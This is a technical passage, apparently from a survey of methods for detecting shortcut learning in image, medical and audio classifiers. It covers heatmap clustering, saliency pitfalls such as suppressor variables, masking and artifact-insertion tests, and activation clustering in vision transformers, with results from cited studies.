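ImageNet, a collection with hundreds of classes and over a million photographs, has too many clusters for anyone to inspect them all. Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to this scale by ranking the clusterings of different classes with Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates groups of points. For two clusters, it maximises

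(m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the clusters' means along that direction and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. Two clusters with means of 0 and 6 and variances of 1 score 18. If the means are 0 and 2, the score is only 2. Reviewers would start with the class that scored 18.

Heatmap clustering has been used to analyse artifacts and biases in ImageNet, the Adience face dataset and the ISIC2019 skin photographs. The ranking saves time but doesn't distinguish artifacts from valid features. It also places artifacts that separate cleanly higher, so a subtle one could end up far down the list.

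### Using relevance from inner layers

Pixel heatmaps work well for the copyright tag because it is always in roughly the same place, but a ruler in a skin photograph can lie along any edge and at any angle. Suppose two heatmaps are shrunk to four cells each, and the model relies on a ruler in the first cell of one image and the last cell of the other. The heatmaps are then (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which don't overlap even though the model used the same feature in both images.

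Layer-wise relevance propagation also assigns relevance to every unit it passes through on the way to the pixels. In an image network, the units in a layer form channels, each of which detects one pattern across the whole image. Taking the highest relevance in each channel, called max-pooling, preserves which pattern mattered but discards where it was. If one channel responds to rulers and another to the edges of moles, two images with rulers in different places might both have scores of (5, 1) and land in the same cluster.

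Relevance scores from inner layers can also help when artifacts overlap with other features or cover the whole image. For example, a colour cast and a background texture occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap can't separate them. If different channels respond to the two, the relevance scores of those channels can show which one the model used.

Pahde and colleagues compared pixel and inner-layer relevance in a study of four medical datasets, three of images and one of twelve-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The image datasets already had artifacts. The researchers also inserted one artifact into some samples of a single class in each dataset, so they would know exactly where it was.

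| Dataset | Task | Existing artifacts | Inserted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin photographs | Detect melanoma | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in melanoma images |
| HyperKvasir, images of the digestive tract | Detect abnormalities | Insertion tubes, mostly in normal images | Timestamp in images with disease |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Detect an enlarged heart | Pacemakers, more common with an enlarged heart | Extra brightness in images with an enlarged heart |
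| PTB-XL, ECGs | Detect heart disease | None studied | Static noise in the first second of one lead, in recordings with an enlarged left ventricle |

The comparison used the melanoma images and a ResNet50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18 that Delzer and Bender used. For the inner-layer version, the researchers took the relevance after the third of the network's four main blocks and max-pooled it. The black circle formed a cluster in both versions, as expected, since it surrounds the lesion in the same way each time. The ruler images formed a cluster only in the inner-layer version and were scattered among the others on the map of pixel heatmaps.

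Looking for unusual clusters can also miss shortcuts that the model uses often. If 60% of the diseased images in HyperKvasir had a timestamp, relying on the timestamp would be the model's normal behaviour for that class. Prototypical Concept-based eXplanations (PCX), which Pahde and colleagues also used, is better suited to this case because it describes both common and rare behaviour.

PCX fits a Gaussian mixture model to the max-pooled relevance scores of a class. The model treats the samples as coming from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

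p(r) = Σₖ πₖ N(r; μₖ, Σₖ)

In this formula, *r* is a sample's list of relevance scores, πₖ is the share of samples that belong to cloud *k*, and *N* is a normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ, which describes the cloud's spread. The mean μₖ is a prototype, a typical pattern of relevance across the channels. A reviewer can check which channels have high relevance in each prototype and what they respond to. In the timestamp example, one prototype might have a πₖ of 0.6 and high relevance in the channels that respond to the timestamp. The reviewer can also compare the prototypes to see which ones stand out.

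SpRAy and PCX both made the extra brightness in the chest X-rays easy to find, but clustering the network's units instead of the samples did not. PCX also helped with the static noise in the ECGs. Together, the methods detected every artifact in the study. However, the researchers already knew which artifacts to look for, and no single method was best for all of them.

### When preprocessing creates the artifact

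Brain scans can have a problem similar to the padding around the aeroplanes, but more serious. Before training a model on magnetic resonance images, researchers often remove everything outside the brain, a step called skull-stripping. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested how skull-stripping affects networks that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from ADNI, a widely used research collection.

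The researchers trained the same small network on whole-head scans and on skull-stripped scans. They also made black-and-white versions of both, in which every point brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter, so a network that needed the texture of brain tissue should have done much worse. For each version, they repeated the training with ten splits of the data and three starting points. They tested the networks on scans from their own region in Austria. The table gives average accuracy in percent for four of the eight versions.

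| Training and test images | ADNI test scans | Local scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, normal greyscale | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Skull-stripped, normal greyscale | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, low threshold | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6 | 52.2 |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised accuracy by more than ten points, and removing the texture afterwards lowered it only slightly. The average heatmaps of the networks trained on skull-stripped scans highlighted the outline of the brain, where skull-stripping had created a sharp edge against a black background. On the local scans, the advantage from skull-stripping almost disappeared, and the accuracy of two of the networks trained on black-and-white scans fell close to the 50% expected from guessing.

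Tinauer and colleagues also clustered the heatmaps, but the average heatmaps and the comparison between versions are already enough evidence of the artifact. Clustering alone would not reliably find it, because every skull-stripped scan has the new outline, whether or not the person has Alzheimer's. The two groups differ in the size and shape of the brain inside that outline.

That also makes it debatable whether the network's behaviour is a shortcut. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors use brain volume as a marker, so the outline contains real information. The paper objects that the processing steered the networks towards volume and away from other signs of the disease. The local results support this concern. After skull-stripping, brain volumes in the local scans differed systematically from those in ADNI, despite identical processing. But the local patients and healthy volunteers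 came from separate studies, and differences between those studies may have contributed to the drop.

### How accurate the resulting labels are

Finding a cluster that points to an artifact is easier than correctly labelling every sample that contains it. Delzer and Bender tested the labelling on the datasets described earlier, where they knew the value of the spurious feature for every image. They used SpRAy with a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that can restrict the backward pass to chosen channels. In most of these datasets, the smallest groups contain only 10 of the 1,000 training and validation images.

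The table shows how well SpRAy identified these small groups. The last column gives the share of SpRAy's assignments to each group that were correct, which the study calls label accuracy.

| Dataset and version | Class | True size of small group | Images SpRAy assigned to it | Correct assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 (81.8%) |
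| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square | 10 | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 (20.0%) |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 (58.3%) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Metastases | 10 | 11 | 8 (72.7%) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Metastases | 10 | 11 | 9 (81.8%) |

The large groups on Squares were at least 98% accurate, so the labels there were close to perfect. SpRAy produced no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond, for the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling, or for the healthy tissue in the symmetric version of Camelyon17. (The study's text names the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling as the failure, but its tables report labels for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

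The 20% figure for CelebA Smiling is precision. SpRAy assigned 30 of the 500 people who weren't smiling to the group with the more opaque watermark, and those 30 included six of the ten people who belonged there. A random selection of 30 would contain 0.6 of those ten on average. The assignments would be poor labels for correcting a model, since 24 of the 30 are wrong, but a person who checked those 30 images would find more than half of the group.

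### How much the small groups explain

Delzer and Bender suggest that one reason for the poor results is that a group of only ten examples may be too varied to form a recognisable cluster. The copyright tag in PASCAL VOC was much easier in this respect, since it appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, compared with 2% of a class here.

But group size can't be the whole explanation. The small groups in Squares also had ten images, and SpRAy identified nearly all of them. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the healthy images are split evenly, with 250 from each hospital, yet SpRAy's labels for those two groups were only 71.3% and 64.5% accurate, when guessing would give about 50%. SpRAy did worse in the symmetric version, where the split was 490 to 10 and it produced no usable labels for the healthy images. Larger groups therefore seem to help, but they don't make a subtle colour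 cast easy to detect.

The Follicles dataset shows the same pattern. All of its groups have more than 100 images, yet label accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 96.5%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the group sizes reported with them don't match those in the paper's description of the dataset.

The type of feature probably matters at least as much. Background brightness in Squares is simple and fills most of the image. Gender in CelebA Blond is a combination of many cues, which may produce different heatmaps for different people. The watermark in CelebA Smiling is harder to detect than the similar copyright tag, because every photograph has a watermark and only its opacity varies. Watermarks that are 49% and 51% opaque belong to different groups, although a model would hardly treat them differently. Follicle size has the same problem, with many images near the boundary between small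 and large. Separating these explanations would require varying the size of the groups while keeping the feature the same, which the study did not do.

### Drawing the clusters by hand

A person made the SpRAy labels in the table by drawing around clusters on a t-SNE or UMAP map. Delzer and Bender also tried four clustering algorithms (k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN), but these almost never produced usable labels. Only DBSCAN, which finds dense regions separated by sparse ones, occasionally came close.

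Here the small groups are a more convincing explanation. K-means, for example, searches for the division that minimizes the total squared distance between samples and their cluster centres. With 490 samples in one group and 10 in the other, cutting the large group in half can reduce this total more than separating the ten. If the large group has a bell-shaped spread, the ten would have to be roughly six standard deviations from its centre before separating them gave the smaller total. With two groups of 250, less than two standard deviations can be enough.

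A person can notice even a small island of points on a map, but the maps need careful reading too. UMAP tended to separate the groups more sharply but broke the majority into several pieces, which could be mistaken for different strategies. The t-SNE maps were smoother and often arranged images by the value of the spurious feature, without a clear boundary. The researchers found it best to compare several maps with different settings.

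They also knew which feature they were looking for, so they could try different settings until the map separated the samples by brightness or opacity. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their results. The label accuracies are therefore closer to a best case than to what a developer searching for an unknown artifact should expect.

### Choosing the layer

The layer from which SpRAy takes the relevance scores affected the labels more than any other setting. People usually choose deeper layers because these tend to represent more complex features. The last or second-to-last layer before the output usually worked best for Follicles, CelebA Smiling and Camelyon17. But for the symmetric version of Squares, layer 6 clearly separated bright backgrounds from dark ones, while layer 12, the last before the output, split the majority group into fragments. A simple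 feature like brightness may be more distinct early in the network, before later layers combine it with other features.

The researchers had no reliable way to pick the layer in advance, so they had to try several and inspect each map. The appearance of the heatmaps didn't help much either. On CelebA, heatmaps that were easy to interpret often failed to produce useful clusters, while less readable ones worked well on Squares. Clustering needs relevance patterns that are consistent within a group and different between groups, even if a person can't make sense of them. A heatmap's usefulness for clustering is also separate from whether it faithfully shows what the model used.

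Some of SpRAy's failures to recover the intended feature revealed other features that had not been annotated. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, all of these images happened to show healthy tissue, and SpRAy grouped them by the bar instead of by hospital colour. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped people by background colour instead of by gender. An unexpected link like the one between the black bar and healthy tissue is what a search for unannotated artifacts should find. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so they could not measure how much the networks relied on them.

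## Testing whether the model really uses a highlighted feature

A heatmap may highlight a watermark because the model relies on it, or only because the heatmap method picks out sharp edges and bright pixels regardless of what the model has learned. To find out whether the model uses the watermark, developers have to change something, such as the image or the training data, and measure the effect on the predictions.

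### Heatmaps of a harmless watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark in a fixed position, so the watermark helps to predict the class. In the balanced version, half of each class has the watermark, so it doesn't help. The third version has no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and tested each network on all three. The table gives the average AUC.

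| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the class. The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets.

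The researchers then computed heatmaps for each test image with and without the watermark. They used two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation and three other methods. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel as the image fades in from a blank one, and Gradient SHAP averages a similar calculation over several starting images. Deconvolution passes the output back through the network and keeps only the positive signals.

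Each heatmap was scored by the ratio of the average importance in the watermark's area to the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for images without the watermark and about 2 for images with it, for all three kinds of network. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raised the share explained by training data to 8% to 31%, but this doesn't help detect a shortcut, because those networks gave the watermark the most importance.

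A standard edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, highlighted much the same areas. The researchers also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had the high values, and retrained the networks. Accuracy hardly changed and the watermark was as useful as before, but Gradient SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present.

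A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with brightness as the artifact. For some networks, half of the animal pictures in the training data were darkened and half of the vehicle pictures were brightened. The AUC of these networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. Yet four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images regardless of the training data.

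These results are strong evidence that a single heatmap does not prove a shortcut, but they cover only one network design and each method's default settings. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values of the scores, which discards whether a pixel pushed the output towards "dog" or "cat". A confounded network should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog", so signed scores might have separated the networks better.

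The horse pictures also show that salience does not always dominate the heatmaps, since the copyright tag formed clusters in one model's heatmaps and not in the other's. But the two models differ in much more than what they learned, and the edited pictures were the stronger evidence in that study.

### Suppressor variables

Even a heatmap that correctly showed which pixels the model used would not prove that it had learned a shortcut. A good model sometimes has to use a feature that says nothing about the class, because the feature helps it remove noise from another one. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example with two features:

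x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

Here *z* is the class, either +1 or −1, and η is noise. Suppose η is +2 or −2 at random, whatever the class. Then predicting the class from x₂ alone is no better than guessing. The feature x₁ contains the class, but a sample with *z* = +1 and η = −2 has x₁ = −1, which looks like the other class. Since x₁ − x₂ is always *z*, the best linear model gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, with the opposite sign.

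A translucent watermark can work the same way. If it covers part of a dog and part of a plain wall, a network can estimate the watermark's brightness from the wall and subtract it from the dog.

Deleting the suppressor looks just like deleting a shortcut. If x₂ is set to 0 in the example, the output becomes *z* + η, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Wilming and colleagues derive the effect for normally distributed noise. Removing the suppressor increases the model's squared error by

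α²c²s₁²

where α is the weight on x₁, *c* is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in x₁. The increase is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated and there is nothing to subtract. Shuffling the suppressor's values between samples, another common test of importance, doubles the increase.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) benchmarks popular explanation methods and finds that many do poorly when suppressors are present. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that assign importance to suppressors cannot be used to answer questions about confounding.

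A heatmap can't show whether a suspected watermark is more common in one class, but researchers can check by labeling a random sample of images and counting how often it occurs in each class. A watermark on half the dogs and half the cats offers no shortcut by itself. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network that uses such a watermark only to subtract it would be unnecessary and could reduce its accuracy.

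### When nobody knows what to look for

Checking a suspected watermark is easier than noticing an unknown one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder case in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class and trained models that relied on the added feature. They then compared these models' explanations with those of normal models.

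Heatmaps were compared using a standard measure of how similar two images look. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
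| Normal model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps highlight the tag when the model relies on it. The second shows that they highlight it nearly as much when the model doesn't, which agrees with the watermark experiment. The third row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this developer. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

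They also tested concept vectors and influence functions. Concept vectors revealed the tag and the stripes only when someone specifically tested for them, and influence functions required choosing a test image with the artifact. In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been told about the artifact did not reliably reject the faulty models.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their check, the comparison in the third row gave 0.991 for ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for random noise. The table's values of 0.35 to 0.39 are also ambiguous, because two normal models might produce rather different heatmaps too.

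A different measure, the Explainer Divergence Score, is how accurately a separate classifier can tell from a single explanation whether a model relies on an artifact. For each artifact, the classifier trained on explanations from 70 models that relied on it and 70 that did not, and was then tested on explanations from 30 more models of each kind. A score of 0.5 means that the explanations contain no usable information.

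The artifacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites, which contains simple flat shapes, and 0.99 to 1.00 on 3dshapes, which contains coloured objects in a room. The classifier beat chance even on artifact-free images from classes the artifact had never affected, scoring 0.59 to 0.69 on dSprites and at least 0.98 on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in the 3dshapes heatmaps for these images that a person could have used.

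This result qualifies the findings of both earlier studies. Heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut even when a person would miss it and a single ratio, like the one in the watermark experiment, may not capture it. But the classifier learned from 140 models whose use of the artifact was already known, and a developer with one model and an unknown artifact has no such examples.

Later work on sound gives a more practical result. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained models on recordings in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. To explain a prediction, they silenced many combinations of short segments and measured how the output changed. They then had six audio-language models describe the most important tenth of each recording. A language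 model extracted the recurring concepts from these descriptions, and the researchers kept those that at least three of the six models supported.

The table shows each model's recall, averaged over the target sound and all other sounds, with and without the accompanying sound in the target recordings.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
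| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Continuous sound |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The first four models had learned the shortcut, and the method clearly identified three of the four sounds. The dog recordings best test the salience objection because they contained a clock that the model had not learned to rely on, and the method did not report it. That is only one negative example, and a clock may be less noticeable than laughter. Still, the method measures the effect of silencing each segment, which may make it less prone to highlighting whatever stands out.

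### How far the objection reaches clustering

SpRAy, the heatmap clustering method, depends on differences between heatmaps more than on whether each map is correct. Suppose a method adds the same false relevance *b* to every heatmap, for instance along a border that all the images share. The distance between two heatmaps stays the same, because

‖(hᵢ + b) − (hⱼ + b)‖ = ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

A bias of this kind therefore doesn't affect the clusters. But a watermark that appears in only some images adds *b* only to their heatmaps, which moves those heatmaps away from the rest even if the model ignores the watermark.

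The watermark experiment suggests that this could happen in practice. The importance ratios for images with and without the watermark were well separated for every kind of network. Clark and colleagues also found that the watermark was clearly visible in the pattern that explained the most variation among the heatmaps of watermarked images, even for networks trained without watermarks. However, they did not cluster the heatmaps, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether a harmless watermark would form its own cluster. One test would be to run SpRAy on the confounded and balanced networks with the same test images. If the watermark formed a cluster for both, the cluster would show only that the images had a watermark.

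SpRAy picked out a black bar in the Camelyon17 tissue images. The network may have used the bar as a shortcut, or the bar may only have stood out in the heatmaps. A model can also rely on a feature that barely shows in a heatmap, such as a faint colour cast.

Clustering is therefore useful for finding candidate artifacts, but a cluster alone is weak evidence that the model relies on the artifact. The person reviewing the cluster can recognise a watermark as irrelevant to the task, but needs a further test to know whether it affects the predictions. The relevance scores of inner layers, which Pahde and colleagues also clustered, have not been tested for the same bias towards salient features.

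### Inserting or removing the artifact

The most direct test is to add the artifact to images that don't have it and see whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues measured this with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the artifact and that the model did not assign to the suspect class, added the artifact, and calculated the share that the model then assigned to that class. If adding a hospital tag changes 180 of 200 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They counted a model as relying on the artifact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for every artifact and class were below 0.1.

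Insertion also works for artifacts in large photograph collections. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) took ImageNet pictures and added objects linked to spurious concepts. The models then predicted absent classes, even though a real ImageNet class was clearly visible. Inserting some concepts reduced accuracy by up to 95%.

An unfamiliar object can disturb any model. In the watermark experiment, the networks trained without watermarks fell from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.87 when half the images in each class had one. These networks could not have learned the watermark as a shortcut, so their performance probably fell because the watermark was new to them or hid part of the animal. It helps to check whether the predictions move consistently towards the suspect class, and to insert an irrelevant object of similar size for comparison.

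The edit should also be realistic. In the suppressor example, changing x₂ from 0 to 2 shifts the output by −2, which could look like a shortcut. Real noise would change both features and leave the output unchanged, because (*z* + 2) − 2 = *z*. Overlaying a complete watermark is therefore more informative than changing only some of its pixels. Removing an artifact is harder than adding one, because the replacement pixels may look unnatural or hide part of the real signal.

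A high score shows that the artifact can change predictions, but not how often it does so on real data, which also depends on how common the artifact is. To run the test, someone must have already identified the artifact and be able to reproduce it. The full effect of a different scanner is much harder to reproduce than a tag, which is easy to paste in.

### Hiding the region that should matter

Developers can run another test without knowing what the artifact is. They hide the part of the input that should determine the answer and check whether the model still gets it right. Tinauer and colleagues did something similar by removing the brain's texture from their scans, and accuracy barely fell.

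In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on complete chest X-rays, on X-rays with the lungs removed and on images of only the lungs. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, and looked at five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Even with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out, the networks had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77, and did worse than the networks on each condition.

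Part of this success could be legitimate, since the heart and the space around the lungs can also show disease. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read some of the masked images. In images without lungs, the resident found only two of the 35 conditions present, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

If a network can learn to predict the class from masked images, the rest of the image contains information about the class, but a network trained on complete images may not use it. Sourget and colleagues also tested networks trained on complete images on masked ones, and the networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. This is more direct evidence that they use information outside the lungs, though the black areas were new to them and may have affected their performance on the two kinds of image differently.

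The test can also miss a shortcut inside the region that should matter. In photographs of the back of the eye, doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a whole rectangle was hidden, while those given only the disc reached 0.78. Although these scores look healthy, the AUC rose to 1.0 when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in one class only. The network was sensitive to the apparent size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. This result also shows that the outline of a mask can reveal the class, even when the mask hides everything inside it.

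Speech recordings allow a similar test, because a recording reduced to its silences should reveal little about a speech disorder. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, cite an earlier finding that a model using only the silences detected Alzheimer's disease in the Pitt corpus with nearly 100% accuracy. They looked for the same problem in five other datasets. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for one of the three sets of audio features they tried.

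| Dataset | Task | Full recording | Silence only | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a motor speech disorder | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Silence worked as well as the full recording on three datasets and worse on the two Parkinson's disease datasets. UCLASS contains only recordings of people who stutter, so the task there was to identify the recording location. The high score confirms that background sound can reveal that location.

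The other results need careful interpretation. TORGO has 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them has only about three people. In DAIC-WOZ, about 76% of participants are not depressed, and always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The equal scores of 0.74 therefore reflect the weakness of the full-recording model as much as the information in silence. The results also depend on the audio features. On MDVR-KCL, silence after noise reduction scored 0.87 with a different feature set. Jouaiti and Ma state that their test does not identify the source of the information or show that all of a model's performance comes from artifacts.

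### Comparing with a model trained on clean data

Comparing the suspect model with one trained on clean data can help show whether it has learned to use a highlighted feature or the feature simply stands out in the input. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech, which raised the model's AUC for "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In one example, the explanation for the model trained on the original recordings highlighted mainly the word "great", but also the cough to some extent. Without that comparison, someone might have treated all of the cough's importance as evidence of a shortcut.

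The two models' training data should differ only in the artifact, which is hard to arrange with real data. In the experiment with accompanying sounds, the dog model trained with clocks scored 0.80 on recordings without clocks, and the clean model scored 0.86. But removing the clock had not reduced the first model's recall, so the gap probably came from chance or from other differences between the training recordings. Training several models of each kind, as Clark and colleagues did, shows how much scores vary by chance.

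The main difficulty with an unannotated artifact is obtaining clean data. Developers can remove the images in a suspicious cluster and retrain, but if the cluster missed some images with the artifact, those will stay in the training set. If the retrained model still responds to the artifact, the developers can't tell whether it learned to do so from those images or would have responded to any unfamiliar object.

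## Clustering activations and mistakes

Heatmap clustering is only as good as the heatmaps, which tend to highlight whatever stands out in an image. Developers can skip the heatmaps and cluster the samples' latent representations directly. They can also cluster samples together with the model's mistakes to find slices.

### Why samples with the same artifact lie close together

Most classifiers compute their output from the last layer's activations with a linear formula, *s* = *w·a* + *b*, where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. Suppose that adding a ruler to a skin photograph changes the activations from *a* to *a′* and the output from *s* to *s′*. The change in the output is *w·(a′ − a)*, which can't exceed the length of *w* times the length of *a′ − a*. Therefore

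‖a′ − a‖ ≥ |s′ − s| / ‖w‖

If the ruler raises the model's probability of melanoma from 50% to 95%, the log-odds rise by about 2.9. With ‖w‖ = 1.5, the activations must move by at least about 2. Whenever a ruler has this effect, it shifts the activations in the same direction along *w*, so images with rulers tend to end up on the same side.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) argue similarly in *No Subclass Left Behind* that if two groups within a class had the same distribution of activations, the model would be equally accurate on both. A group with more errors must therefore lie further across the decision boundary, and a larger gap in accuracy makes the groups easier to separate. In their skin photographs, benign lesions with a brightly coloured patch separated from those without one, although the labels did not record patches.

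A shift does not always produce a visible cluster. For two equally large, bell-shaped groups with the same spread, the combined distribution along a line has two peaks only if the group means are more than two standard deviations apart. Lighting, zoom and the lesion itself also move the activations, and can hide a small shift. A visible cluster may also reflect an artifact that the model ignores, because only movement along *w* affects the output. A cluster in the activations is therefore only a candidate shortcut and needs a further test, as a cluster of heatmaps does.

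### Clustering the activations of a vision transformer

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) built a complete search on this idea in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*. Their model is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. A series of blocks then updates the tokens, and each block uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different patches.

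The search uses validation images and begins by averaging the last block's activations over all the patches:

f(x) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ(x)

Here *T* is the number of patches in image *x*, and hₜ(x) is the final representation of patch *t*. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most, reduces each average to 50 numbers. K-means then divides the images into two clusters. The method keeps the 20 images nearest each cluster's centre.

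The next step looks for the patches that make a cluster distinctive. In attention, every patch has a key, a list of numbers that other patches use to decide how much information to take from it. Kuhn and colleagues average each patch's keys over the block's 12 attention heads, which work in parallel, and give the patch a score:

P(p) = average of ‖K(p) − K(q)‖ over all patches *q* from the other cluster

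K(p) is the averaged key of patch *p*. A patch of blue bandage scores high if the other cluster has nothing like it, while ordinary skin scores low because the other cluster contains plenty of it. The method takes the 200 highest-scoring patches from each cluster and prompts LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text, to describe each in a few words. A language model then summarises the descriptions and suggests a possible shortcut.

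One of these summaries, for the skin photographs, mentioned blue and yellow circles on white backgrounds. Another, for knee X-rays, mentioned the letters "L" and "R", and a third, for photographs of cartons, mentioned Chinese writing on the boxes. Participants in a user study could usually pick out the artifact from such summaries.

### Choosing the shortcut cluster automatically

A person can read the summaries and decide which cluster contains an artifact. Kuhn and colleagues also provide an automatic rule, which picks the cluster with the highest value of

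h + e^(−B₁) + (1 − e^(−B₂))

The first term, *h*, is homogeneity. It is 1 if all the images in the cluster belong to one class and 0 if the cluster has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. A high value is suspicious because a spurious feature occurs mostly in one class.

B₁ and B₂ are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (0 or 1). B₁ covers images from the cluster's majority class. A model that relies on an artifact should be confident and correct on these images, so B₁ should be low and the second term high. B₂ covers the remaining images, which have the artifact but belong to another class. The model should be confident and wrong on these, so B₂ and the third term should be high.

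The skin dataset illustrates how the terms work. Its validation set has about 200 benign and 200 malignant images, and a bandage appears in about 100 of the benign images and one of the malignant ones. Suppose the clustering separates the images with bandages perfectly, and that in this cluster the model gives benign images a 95% probability of being benign and the malignant image a 10% probability of being malignant. Suppose that in the other cluster, the model gives the true class a probability of 85% for malignant images and 70% for benign ones.

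| | Bandage cluster | Other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity, h | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Majority class, e^(−B₁) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Other class, 1 − e^(−B₂) | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The rule picks the right cluster here, mostly because of homogeneity. The second term hardly differs between the clusters, since any accurate model has a low B₁. The third term depends on a single photograph. If the artifact never occurred in the other class, there would be no conflicting samples to measure.

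The rule also always picks a cluster, even if neither contains an artifact, so someone still has to look at the patches. A good model may simply separate the two classes, in which case both clusters would be homogeneous.

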